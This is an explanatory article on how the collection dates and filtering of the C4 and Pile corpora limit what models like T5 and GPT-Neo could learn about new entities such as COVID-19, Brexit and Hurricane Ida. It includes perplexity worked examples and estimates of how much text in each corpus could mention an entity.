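# The Pile and C4: how the collection date of training text limits what language models know about new entities

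## What pretraining data and a knowledge cutoff are

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and the Pile are two large collections of English text that researchers built for training language models, which are programs that predict and generate text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 at Google from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describe it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of text that the volunteer research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources in 2020. Both collections are public, and many of the open models that researchers study learned from one or the other. A language model learns about people, products and events from text like this, so it won't know about anything that appeared after the text was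 collected unless someone supplies the information another way.

The word COVID-19 illustrates the limit. The World Health Organization announced the name on 11 February 2020, in its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020), and had learned of the outbreak only on 31 December 2019. Raffel and colleagues pretrained T5 on C4, whose web text dates from about eight months before the WHO learned of the outbreak, so that text cannot contain the word or any news of the disease. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on the Pile, which could include both. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) dates the collection of the text to between 1 June and 1 September 2020. The Pile includes every article that the medical archive PubMed Central held that June, when journals were already publishing heavily on the disease. The two models also differ in design, but that does not explain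 this gap, because GPT-Neo would lack the word too if EleutherAI had trained it on C4.

### Pretraining and fixed weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and it uses a fixed body of text called a pretraining corpus. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model a stretch of them. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token would get a slightly higher probability next time. This is called self-supervised training (Vassar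 College course slides, 2025) because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it.

T5 learned from a variant of the same exercise. Raffel and colleagues removed a random 15% of the tokens in each passage, put a placeholder in each gap and trained the model to produce the missing text. For example, the program might cut "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and T5 has to restore them. GPT-Neo works from left to right and only predicts what comes next. In both designs the loss depends only on the corpus, so a name that doesn't occur in the corpus has no effect on the weights.

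A name can be in the corpus but not in the text a model was trained on. Raffel and colleagues trained the baseline in their experiments for 524,288 steps on about 34 billion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, count 156 billion tokens in C4, so the baseline was trained on roughly a fifth of the collection (the fraction is approximate because the two counts split words differently). The collection date therefore limits what a model could have learned, but the model may have learned much less.

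After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples for some purpose such as translation or answering questions. Once they release it, its weights stop changing. The model uses them to calculate answers to users' questions, but it does not learn from the conversations. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Entity Cloze By Date* that language models are typically trained once and then "used for years without being updated". T5, whose weights date from 2019, therefore still has no information about COVID-19.

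### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, also called parameters, without relying on information in the prompt. The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model with a request. If a user explains in the prompt that COVID-19 is an infectious disease caused by a coronavirus and then asks T5 to complete a statement about it, T5 can use that explanation. Without the explanation, T5 has no knowledge of COVID-19 to draw on.

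Search also leaves the weights unchanged. A program looks up pages on the web or in a database and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore discuss this morning's news even if its pretraining corpus is a year or more old. A correct answer from such a system is poor evidence of its parametric knowledge, since the answer may have come from a retrieved page.

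Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, object that explaining new entities in the prompt scales badly, because the model has to process the added text again with every request and the input gets longer with each new thing to explain. They still use the prompt for comparison when they test methods that write definitions into the weights. If a definition in the prompt helps a model a great deal, it holds useful information, and writing the same definition into the weights ought to help too.

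### Emerging entities and cutoff dates

An entity is a named thing in the world, such as a person, a product, an organisation, a work or an event. The collection that Onoe and colleagues built in 2022 includes the 2017 Tour de France, Istanbul Airport, the Apple Card and Hurricane Ida. An emerging entity is one that came into existence, or into public view, after a given model's corpus was collected. The same entity can therefore be emerging for one model and not for another. COVID-19 is an emerging entity for BERT, a Google model from 2018, and for T5, but not for GPT-Neo. A recent entry in a reference work does not make an entity emerging. Onoe and colleagues give the example of an ancient queen who could be added to the database Wikidata in 2022.

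Developers tend to report a single cutoff date for a model's training text. For T5, the natural choice is April 2019. No single date suits the Pile as well, because its 22 sources end at different times. A model's answers may also reflect an earlier state of the world than the reported cutoff implies. Researchers therefore also use the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. When a corpus is private, outsiders often have to rely on the developer's statement or infer the cutoff from the model's answers.

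### A changed fact and a new entity

If a country gets a new prime minister shortly after a corpus is collected, a model trained on that corpus will go on naming the previous one. The corpus mentions the country, the office and the previous prime minister, probably thousands of times. Updating the model requires replacing one link between things it already represents. These may well include the new prime minister, as a former minister or party leader.

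A model has no stored facts to update about a hurricane that formed after its training text was collected. It can still process the name, because a tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces (T5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces). But nothing in the weights connects those pieces to the storm, including where it struck, how strong it was, or how people responded.

Most early research on updating models dealt with changed facts. Onoe and colleagues (2023) describe a typical experiment, which replaces the place in a statement of the form "X was born in Y", changes the model's weights to match, and checks whether the model gives the new answer to a paraphrase. One well-known method, ROME, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by finding and rewriting what the weights already store about the tower. Onoe and colleagues therefore consider it less suitable for an entity about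 which the weights store nothing. Their own task tests what a model can infer from a one-sentence definition. For example, given that *Dracula* is a horror serial on television, a model should infer that watching it makes people feel scared, although the definition never mentions fear.

Some entities are hard to classify as new or known. The serial *Dracula* dates from 2020, but the name had belonged to a novel and a vampire for more than a century, so a model that knows nothing of the serial will still have many associations with the word, most of them helpful here. Brexit is more awkward. Onoe and colleagues wanted only entities that their models had never seen, so they drew them from those dated between January 2020 and September 2021. Brexit is among them because the United Kingdom left the European Union on 31 January 2020. But newspapers had been printing the word for years, and C4,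 which includes many news sites, must contain it many times. For T5, Brexit is a known entity with a changed fact, since the departure has now happened.

A wholly new entity is a better test of how the collection date affects a model than a new fact about a known entity. A model might learn who the next prime minister will be from a correct prediction in a 2018 text, but no text from 2018 contains the name COVID-19, because the name did not exist yet.

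### Cloze tests and perplexity

To find out what a model has stored about an entity, researchers often use a cloze test, in which the model fills in or scores a missing part of a sentence. One item from *Entity Cloze By Date* states that mRNA vaccines "do not affect or reprogram" something, and the missing words are "DNA inside the cell". The simplest way of marking such a test is to see whether the model's guess matches. That is a harsh standard for a blank with many reasonable fillings, so researchers more often look at how probable the model finds the true words, and they express this as perplexity:

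$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens being scored, and $p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The negative log-probability of a token is its pretraining loss, so perplexity puts the average loss on a more readable scale. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

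The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third at every step. Model B has learned that red is common and gives it 0.8, with 0.1 each for blue and green. Model C, which is not in the textbook, also gives red 0.8, but blue was very rare in its training text, so it gives blue 0.001 and green the remaining 0.199.

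| Model | Probability of red | Probability of blue | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.639 | 1.89 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.001 | 1.560 | 4.76 |

For model B, the sum is four times 0.223 (for red) plus 2.303 (for blue), or 3.195. Dividing by five gives 0.639, and the exponential of 0.639 is 1.89. Model A's score of 3 means that its uncertainty equals that of a choice among three equally likely words. Model C predicts four of the five words as well as B does, but it still scores worse than A, which has no information about which word comes next. One very unexpected word can dominate the score of a short text, and a sentence about an unfamiliar entity is likely to contain such words.

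Perplexity isn't a fair way to compare T5 with GPT-Neo. According to *N-gram Language Models*, two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical, and these two models divide text into different tokens. T5 also uses the words on both sides of a blank, while GPT-Neo uses only those on the left. A lower perplexity for T5 therefore doesn't show that it has learned more. Researchers can instead compare a model with itself, on older and newer entities or before and after an update. In their measurements, Gao and colleagues avoid the vocabulary problem by converting the loss into bits per byte of text, since the number of bytes doesn't depend on how a model splits words.

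Another weakness of such tests is that the model may have memorised a test sentence from its training text, which would make its perplexity on that sentence misleadingly low. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for items from LAMA, an older cloze test of factual knowledge, and found 4.6% of the items in one part and 5.7% in another, word for word. Sentences about events in 2021 avoid this problem because C4 was collected earlier and cannot contain them.

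### The models that learned from each corpus

The best-known models pretrained on C4 are T5 and Switch Transformer, a Google design for very large models described in *Switch Transformers* (2021). The Pile has been used to train more models. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on it in three sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. GPT-J, which has about six billion weights, was also trained on the Pile, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page. So were GPT-NeoX and EleutherAI's later Pythia models. According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), as of April 2023 GPT-Neo, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were the only public model families that came in a range of sizes and had fully public training data, and all three were trained on the Pile.

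Research on knowledge update, which means giving a trained model information it did not learn in pretraining, relied on these models largely because they are open. Anyone can download the weights, change them and read the exact probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The training text is open as well. Dodge and colleagues put a copy of C4 online because recreating it with the original scripts cost thousands of dollars, and for a time they also ran a search index that let researchers check whether a name occurred in it. *Pythia* (2023) explains that the developers of the Pythia models saved them at intervals during training, and that each saved version can be matched to the exact text the model had seen by that point.

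The other attraction is that the text has a known date. In their 2023 experiments, Onoe and colleagues used T5 and GPT-Neo side by side and gave the date of each model's training data in a footnote, 2019 for T5 and 2020 for GPT-Neo. Those years are enough to show that neither model could have learned about an entity from 2021. They aren't enough for an entity from the spring of 2020, because whether GPT-Neo could have learned about it depends on which of the Pile's sources would have mentioned it and when that source ends.

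## When the text in C4 and the Pile was collected

C4 comes from a single nine-day crawl of the web. The Pile's sources end at different times, from before 1919 to September 2020, so a researcher has to date each one separately.

### From the April 2019 crawl to C4

A crawler is a program that visits web addresses, saves the pages and follows their links to other pages. According to Common Crawl's *April 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019), its crawler ran from 18 to 26 April 2019 and captured 2.5 billion pages. About 750 million, or 30%, had addresses that no earlier Common Crawl archive contained, and the rest were new copies from addresses captured before.

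The crawler took new addresses from site maps and news feeds, from links close to the home pages of the 60 million highest-ranked hosts and domains, and from a random sample of a billion links in the March crawl. The rankings were based on link data from November 2018 to January 2019. They didn't include websites that opened in March 2019, so the crawler was less likely to reach those sites. C4 therefore probably contains less text from the last few weeks before the crawl than its date suggests.

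Common Crawl also publishes the plain text of each page, and the Google team that built C4 started from that. Much of it was menus, error messages and gibberish, so the team applied a set of simple rules:

- Keep a page only if a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is in English.
- Keep a line only if it ends in closing punctuation and has at least three words.
- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
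- Drop any page that contains a curly bracket (a sign of program code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or any word on a public list of obscene terms.
- Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript".
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once, keep one copy.

Dodge and colleagues published C4 at three levels of filtering, and their counts show how much text the rules removed.

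| Stage | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 crawl, all languages | 2.5 billion | not counted |
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The filters kept a third of the English pages but only a ninth of the text, because they delete lines inside a page as well as whole pages. (The introduction to the Dodge paper calls the 365 million items "domains", but a later definition makes clear that each one is the text from a single web address.)

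The word list removed 30 million pages, which were 8% of the pages left by the other rules but held 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages in C4, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. One listed word removes the whole page, including every name on it. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removes text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people, so C4 probably has worse coverage of entities known mainly in those communities.

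C4 is a broad but lopsided sample of the web. Google's patent search contributes more text than any other website, and another patent site is in the top ten. Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera and several publishers of open-access journals are also near the top. Up to about a tenth of the Google patents are machine translations, from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English.

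Dodge and colleagues also found that 51.3% of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is an imperfect guide to where a page comes from, since an Indian company may rent a server in Virginia, but a gap that wide suggests C4 contains much less about new Indian companies or politicians than about American ones.

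### How old the text in C4 is

The crawl date limits how new the text in C4 can be, but a page that Common Crawl captured in April 2019 may have been online since 2003. Web pages rarely carry a reliable date, so Dodge and colleagues estimated when people wrote the text by using the day the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, first indexed each page's address. They did this for a random sample of a million addresses from C4. By this measure, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019. The rest form a long tail, with a noticeable amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

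A page must have existed by the date when the Internet Archive first indexed it, but it may be older, because the Archive sometimes indexes a page many months after its creation. The text at an address can also change after that date. If the Archive first indexed a newspaper's home page in 2009, the method assigns 2009 to that page, even if Common Crawl captured headlines there from April 2019. The method therefore makes some text look newer than it is and some look older, and the sample cannot be used to tell which error is larger.

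A bigger problem is that the Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses. The 92% presumably covers only the indexed pages. If so, pages from 2011 to 2019 could make up anywhere from 60% of C4 (if every unindexed page is older) to 95% (if none is). The true share is probably towards the top of that range, since the Archive has had less time to find new pages than old ones.

Uncertainty about the text's age does not affect the end date of 26 April 2019. The age matters mainly for entities that appeared shortly before the crawl. Apart from advance coverage, a phone launched in February 2019 can be mentioned only in text from the last two or three months of a collection that spans two decades.

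### The Pile's sources and their end dates

EleutherAI built 15 of the Pile's 22 sources itself and took the other seven from earlier projects. It repeated the sources that it considered high in quality, so a source's size on disk is a poor guide to how much it contributes. English Wikipedia takes up only 6.38 GiB, for example, but each article appears three times in one pass through the Pile. Gao and colleagues therefore give each source a weight, which is its share of the text after repetition. The table below combines these weights with end dates from Gao and colleagues and from Biderman and colleagues.

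| Source | Weight | Last date covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News (technology forum) | 0.62% | about 20 September 2020 |
| US patents | 3.65% | September 2020 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.88% | 1 September 2020 |
| arXiv (research preprints) | 8.96% | July 2020 |
| GitHub (program code) | 7.59% | 1 July 2020 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 5.13% | 1 July 2020 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.60% | 1 July 2020 |
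| PubMed Central (medical articles) | 14.40% | June 2020 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10.01% | links up to April 2020 |
| Pile-CC (Common Crawl pages) | 18.11% | "2020" |
| English Wikipedia | 1.53% | 1 March 2020 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 0.38% | "2020" |
| NIH ExPorter (US grant abstracts) | 0.30% | "present" |
| Books3 | 12.07% | none stated |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 6.12% | none stated |
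| PubMed abstracts | 3.07% | none stated |
| BookCorpus2 (self-published books) | 0.75% | none stated |
| OpenSubtitles (film and television) | 1.55% | a 2016 collection |
| EuroParl (European Parliament) | 0.73% | 2012 |
| Enron emails | 0.14% | early 2000s |
| Project Gutenberg books | 2.17% | before 1919 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.24% | generated exercises |

The last five sources, 5.8% of the Pile by weight, are inherently old or unrelated to events. They expose a model to dialogue, legislative prose, older English and arithmetic, but they could not have included new entities no matter when EleutherAI downloaded them.

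Pile-CC is the largest source in the Pile and has one of the vaguest dates. EleutherAI listed Common Crawl's files from 2013 to 2020, divided the list into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 chosen at random. It then kept roughly a quarter of the pages, using a classifier that favoured pages resembling those in OpenWebText2. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) places the last crawl in early 2020 but does not give the month. *March/April 2020 crawl archive now available* (Nagel, 2020) reports that the spring crawl ran from 28 March to 10 April and that Common Crawl planned to start the next one in the last week of May. If the early-2020 date is right, no page in Pile-CC was collected after 10 April 2020.

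The newest crawls may also have contributed very little to Pile-CC. If each chunk held neighbouring files from a single crawl, 22 chunks could not have covered every crawl from 2013 to early 2020, and the most recent crawl might be missing altogether. If Pile-CC's files are spread evenly over those years, Common Crawl captured about six sevenths of them before the April 2019 crawl that produced C4. Most of the Pile's general web text would then be older than the web text used to train T5.

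The April 2020 cutoff for OpenWebText2 applies to the links used to find its pages. EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication*, a guide to rebuilding the collection, describes one program that extracted web addresses from an archive of Reddit posts and a second that then downloaded the pages. The Reddit archive usually ran a few months behind. EleutherAI expected to add later months to OpenWebText2 as the archive caught up, but the version in the Pile stops at April 2020. An article from June 2020 is therefore missing, because nobody could have linked to it by April. But if EleutherAI downloaded the pages in the summer of 2020, as the general dates for the Pile imply, a page linked on Reddit in 2015 and edited in June 2020 would be in the Pile with the June text.

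Several sources include only text that readers had already approved of, which makes the newest text less likely to be included. A Reddit link needed a combined score of at least three, a Stack Exchange answer needed three upvotes, and a GitHub project needed more than 100 stars. A project that began in May 2020 had only weeks to collect them. These sources probably contain less text from their last few months, although their stated end dates are exact.

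### Contradictions in the Pile's dates

A year after the Pile's release, Biderman and colleagues wrote its datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. They give the collection window as 1 June to 1 September 2020, but they also say the Hacker News data ends at post number 24,531,712, which they date to about 20 September. The post number is better evidence because it is specific and anyone can look it up, while the three-month window reads like a summary. The patents also run into September.

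The two accounts of when the Pile's arXiv collection ended differ by a few weeks. The datasheet gives 1 July 2020, but the last file that Gao and colleagues list carries arXiv's label for July 2020, so the Pile contains at least some papers from that month. For Hacker News and PhilPapers, the datasheet still has the placeholder "[date]". It gives February 2004 as the end date for the Enron emails, although investigators had gathered them by May 2002. That error doesn't matter here, but it is a reason not to treat any single date in the datasheet as accurate to the day.

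Researchers cannot sort the Pile's documents by date, because EleutherAI removed the metadata and kept only the text. The Ubuntu chat logs are an exception, since each day's log begins with its date.

Books3, the court opinions, the PubMed abstracts and BookCorpus2, which together make up 22% of the Pile, have no stated end date. The court opinions and abstracts came from databases that grow continually, so they may well reach the summer of 2020. Books take longer to write and publish, so they are unlikely to mention anything from that summer, though a self-published novel could. The only firm limit for the whole collection is its release date, 1 January 2021.

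### How much of the Pile could mention an entity from 2020

The weights allow a rough estimate. Let $w_i$ be the weight of source $i$ and $e_i$ its last date. An entity that first appeared at time $t$ can occur only in sources that end later, and their combined share of the Pile is

$$S(t) = \sum_{i:\; e_i > t} w_i$$

For an entity from April 2020, eight sources have a stated end date that is clearly late enough: PubMed Central, arXiv, GitHub, Stack Exchange, the patents, the Ubuntu logs, Hacker News and YouTube. Their weights, in that order, add up as follows:

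$$14.40 + 8.96 + 7.59 + 5.13 + 3.65 + 0.88 + 0.62 + 0.60 = 41.83\%$$

For an entity from July 2020, only the patents, the Ubuntu logs and Hacker News clearly remain as possible sources, and they make up 5.15% of the Pile. Including the doubtful sources gives the wider range in this table.

| Sources counted | Entity from April 2020 | Entity from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated end date clearly later | 42% | 5% |
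| Plus sources that may reach into the month | 70% (OpenWebText2, Pile-CC) | 14% (arXiv) |
| Plus sources with no precise end date | 93% | 37% |

The top row is the most useful for April. OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC could cover at most the first days or weeks of the month, and the last row includes every book in the Pile, as if any of them might have been written that spring. The middle row is better for July, because the label on the last arXiv file is good evidence that the collection extends into that month.

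Even these figures overstate how much of the Pile could mention things that were new in July. Patents account for 3.65 of the 5.15 percentage points for that month, but an applicant writes the background section of a patent before filing, and the patent office usually takes more than a year to grant the patent. A patent granted in September 2020 is therefore very unlikely to mention something that was new in July. The other two clear sources for July make up 1.5% of the Pile, and both consist of people talking about computers. They might well mention a new programming tool, but probably not a new singer.

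The shares also count the old text in sources that were still growing, so the amount of new text is far smaller. PubMed Central, for example, runs to June 2020 but also holds articles from the 1800s. If 5% of the text in the eight April sources dated from April 2020 or later, which is a generous estimate for archives that go back a decade or more, new text would make up about 2% of the Pile. Only a small part of that would concern any one entity.

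Even so, 2% of the Pile is a lot of text, and C4 has no such text. The two corpora differ even more for entities from May 2019 to early 2020, because Pile-CC, OpenWebText2 and Wikipedia all cover at least part of that period.

### Newer corpora

Biderman and colleagues wrote in January 2022 that EleutherAI did not plan to update the Pile, and that a possible second version with fresh text would be a separate dataset. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes the successor EleutherAI released in 2025, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its contributors include Colin Raffel, who led the work on C4, and Stella Biderman, who helped build the Pile.

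The Common Pile's licensing rule affects what a model can learn from the collection about recent events. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 news sources, including Global Voices, Meduza and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, but no large commercial newspapers. The collection also includes Wikipedia, Wikinews and openly licensed pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots. An entity that only the commercial press covers could still be missing, even if it is years older than the newest snapshot.

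Other open corpora cover much more of the web and include later text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compares three of them: DCLM-Baseline, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, and FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages that Hugging Face selected from its larger FineWeb collection. The table lists their Common Crawl years alongside those of C4 and the Pile.

| Corpus | Common Crawl material |
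|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 only |
| Pile-CC | 2013 to 2020 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2013 to 2022 |
| Nemotron-CC, version 1 | 2013 to 2024 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2013 to 2025 |

These are the years when Common Crawl captured the pages. Cheng and colleagues found that late crawls also contain a good deal of old text, including outdated versions of pages. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular websites. That year, the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. Pile-CC uses crawls from before and after this change, so the pages from its earlier crawls probably come from a narrower set of sites.

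C4 and the Pile were collected before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so neither contains text it wrote, although C4 does include machine-translated patents. Newer corpora contain more AI-generated text. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector for such text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, and found that the estimated share was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. These detectors make mistakes, but phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", also became more common at the same time.

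Researchers kept using both corpora after newer ones became available, but increasingly as one part of a training mix or as a standard for comparison. Cheng and colleagues list C4 among the training data of LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo, three model families from 2023 and 2024 that combined it with other web crawls. OLMo used 20 other crawls, from 2020 to 2023. The developers of Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the standard design for language models, used the Pile to compare performance. In 2025 EleutherAI trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Models trained on the Common Pile did about as well as those trained on the original Pile, and models trained on FineWeb did better than both.

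By October 2026, the Pile and C4 were no longer the obvious choice for studying web text over time. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of their three corpora, which would not be possible with C4 because it comes from a single crawl. Their design also requires dated documents, so they left out the second version of Nemotron-CC, which has no date field. The Pile has none either.

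The old corpora are also becoming harder to inspect. Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* page now carries a notice that its copy no longer works because the source data is unavailable. Dodge and colleagues committed to running their search index for C4 only until the end of 2021. To check whether a name occurs in either corpus, a researcher may have to find a surviving copy and search it directly.

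## How an entity gets into a corpus and how often it must appear to be known

An entity can appear well before a corpus's end date and still be barely mentioned in it. Text about the entity builds up on the web and elsewhere after its first mention. A crawler or an archive captures part of that text, and filters then remove some of it. A model learns about the entity only if enough mentions remain.

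### Counting the mentions that remain

The number of mentions in one pass through a corpus is a sum over its sources:

$$M = \sum_i m_i \, k_i \, r_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of mentions of the entity written in the places source $i$ draws on, from the first mention to the source's end date. The share $k_i$ is the fraction of those mentions that survived capture and filtering, and $r_i$ is the number of times the source repeats in one pass. If a source ends before the first mention, $m_i$ is zero and the source adds nothing, however large it is.

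Some of these factors are public for C4 and the Pile. C4 uses a single source once, and its filters kept about a third of the English pages. Pile-CC, the Pile's web portion, used 0.6% of Common Crawl's files and kept about a quarter of the pages in them. The Pile also includes all of English Wikipedia, repeated three times. Cheng and colleagues describe how C4's builders removed repeated passages of three sentences, while Pile-CC's removed only repeated documents. If 200 newspapers reprint the same agency report, C4 should contain its passages about once, but lightly edited copies could survive in Pile-CC.

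Nobody knows how much of the web a crawl captures, so this example uses illustrative numbers. Suppose people first mention a new board game on 1 January 2019 and then write 4,000 web pages a month about it. Suppose also that each monthly crawl captures 10% of the pages that exist, 0.5% of the pages qualify for OpenWebText2, and 40 Wikipedia articles mention the game by March 2020. The table counts each page once, even if it repeats the name.

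| Source | Pages written in time | Share kept | Repeats | Mentions in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 16,000 | 3.3% | 1 | about 530 |
| Pile-CC | 60,000 | 0.11% | 1 | 66 |
| OpenWebText2 | 60,000 | 0.5% | 2 | 600 |
| English Wikipedia | 40 | 100% | 3 | 120 |
| These three Pile sources | | | | 786 |

The Pile-CC share comes from three factors. An average page from those 15 months was online for about 7.5 monthly crawls, so Common Crawl captured it 0.75 times on average. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.6% and by a quarter gives 0.11%. In this example Pile-CC contributes less than a tenth of the Pile's mentions, although it is the largest source in the collection. (The 0.5% for OpenWebText2 is a guess, and the Pile's total depends heavily on it.)

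If people first mention the game three months later, on 1 April 2019, C4's count falls from about 530 to about 130. The total for the Pile's three sources falls only to about 620 (with proportionally fewer Wikipedia articles), because those sources cover another 11 months or more. The T5 baseline was trained on only about a fifth of C4, so its training text would have included about 105 of the original 530 mentions.

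### Brexit, COVID-19 and Hurricane Ida

The calculation requires the date of the first mention, but databases usually record the date of the event. Onoe and colleagues look up six kinds of date in Wikidata, including start time, announcement date and inception, and assume that no corpus could mention the entity before the earliest of them. The table compares that kind of date with what the two corpora could contain. Its last two columns are inferred from the collection dates, not from a search of the text.

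| Entity | Date of the event | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 31 January 2020 | Many mentions, all from before the departure | Many mentions, a few from after the departure |
| COVID-19 | Outbreak reported 31 December 2019, name announced 11 February 2020 | None | Many mentions, all from the pandemic's first nine months |
| Hurricane Ida | August 2021 | None of this storm | None of this storm |

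For Brexit, the event date gives $m_i = 0$ for C4, which is badly wrong because newspapers had been printing the word for years. The April 2019 crawl began three weeks after the United Kingdom missed its original leaving date of 29 March, so C4 probably contains an unusually large amount of recent text about Brexit, all of which treats the departure as still to come.

The same error affects anything people plan in public. Onoe and colleagues' examples include the 2017 Tour de France and Istanbul Airport. Sports events and airports both attract coverage well before they open. For people the error is reversed, since someone born in 1990 may first appear in the news in 2020. Onoe and colleagues left people out of their dataset because of this gap.

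COVID-19 is a cleaner case because the name is newer than C4, so its count there must be zero. The Pile's Wikipedia snapshot dates from only 19 days after the name was announced, while its PubMed Central text runs until June 2020. A search for the name still misses some text, because for the first six weeks after the outbreak became public, writers called the disease 2019-nCoV or a new coronavirus. The Pile also ends before regulators approved the first vaccines in December 2020, so GPT-Neo could have learned a lot about the disease but nothing about how vaccination went.

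Hurricane Ida formed in August 2021, after text collection for The Pile and C4 had ended, so neither corpus mentions it. A search for the name would still find matches, because forecasters reuse Atlantic storm names every six years unless they retire them, and an earlier Hurricane Ida reached the United States in 2009.

### Counting a name and counting an entity

The 2020 television series *Dracula* has the same problem on a larger scale. A search of C4 for "Dracula" would return pages about Bram Stoker's novel, the films and Halloween costumes, so the count would greatly overstate how much T5 had read about the series. Assuming from the broadcast date that T5 had read nothing about it may also be slightly wrong, since broadcasters announce series long before they air, and a few pages from 2018 or early 2019 could discuss the production. An accurate count requires someone to decide page by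 page which Dracula the writer meant.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count how often a string appears in 380 billion tokens of the Pile and 200 billion of C4. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 1.4 terabytes for C4 and 2.7 for the Pile. According to infini-gram's *Python Package* page, downloading it costs about nine cents per gigabyte, or roughly $125 for C4 and $240 for the Pile. A public server answers most queries in a fraction of a second, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page.

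A count of an entity's mentions is harder to interpret in the Pile than in C4. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that each C4 document comes with its web address and capture date, and that the Pile's documents have neither. A researcher who finds "Brexit" in a Pile document therefore has to work out from the text whether the author wrote before or after Britain left the EU.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured how far string counts can mislead, since a name such as "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. They marked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They then compared this index with plain text search on 1,000 entities, using a Gemini model to judge whether each passage was about the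 entity.

The precision of a search for the exact official name fell to 84% as the number of results examined per entity grew. Adding nicknames and ignoring capital letters reduced it to 27%, so almost three quarters of the matches were about something else. The precision of the paper's own index stayed above 97%. The index also found more correct passages than the text searches for 66% to 80% of the entities, partly because text searches miss passages that refer to the entity in some other way.

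### How many mentions are enough

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked names in C4, the Pile and three other datasets to database entries. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born.

BLOOM, a 2022 multilingual model whose largest version has 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. EleutherAI's models trained on the Pile followed the same pattern. Accuracy rose gradually with the logarithm of the count, so these results don't give a minimum number of documents for learning a fact.

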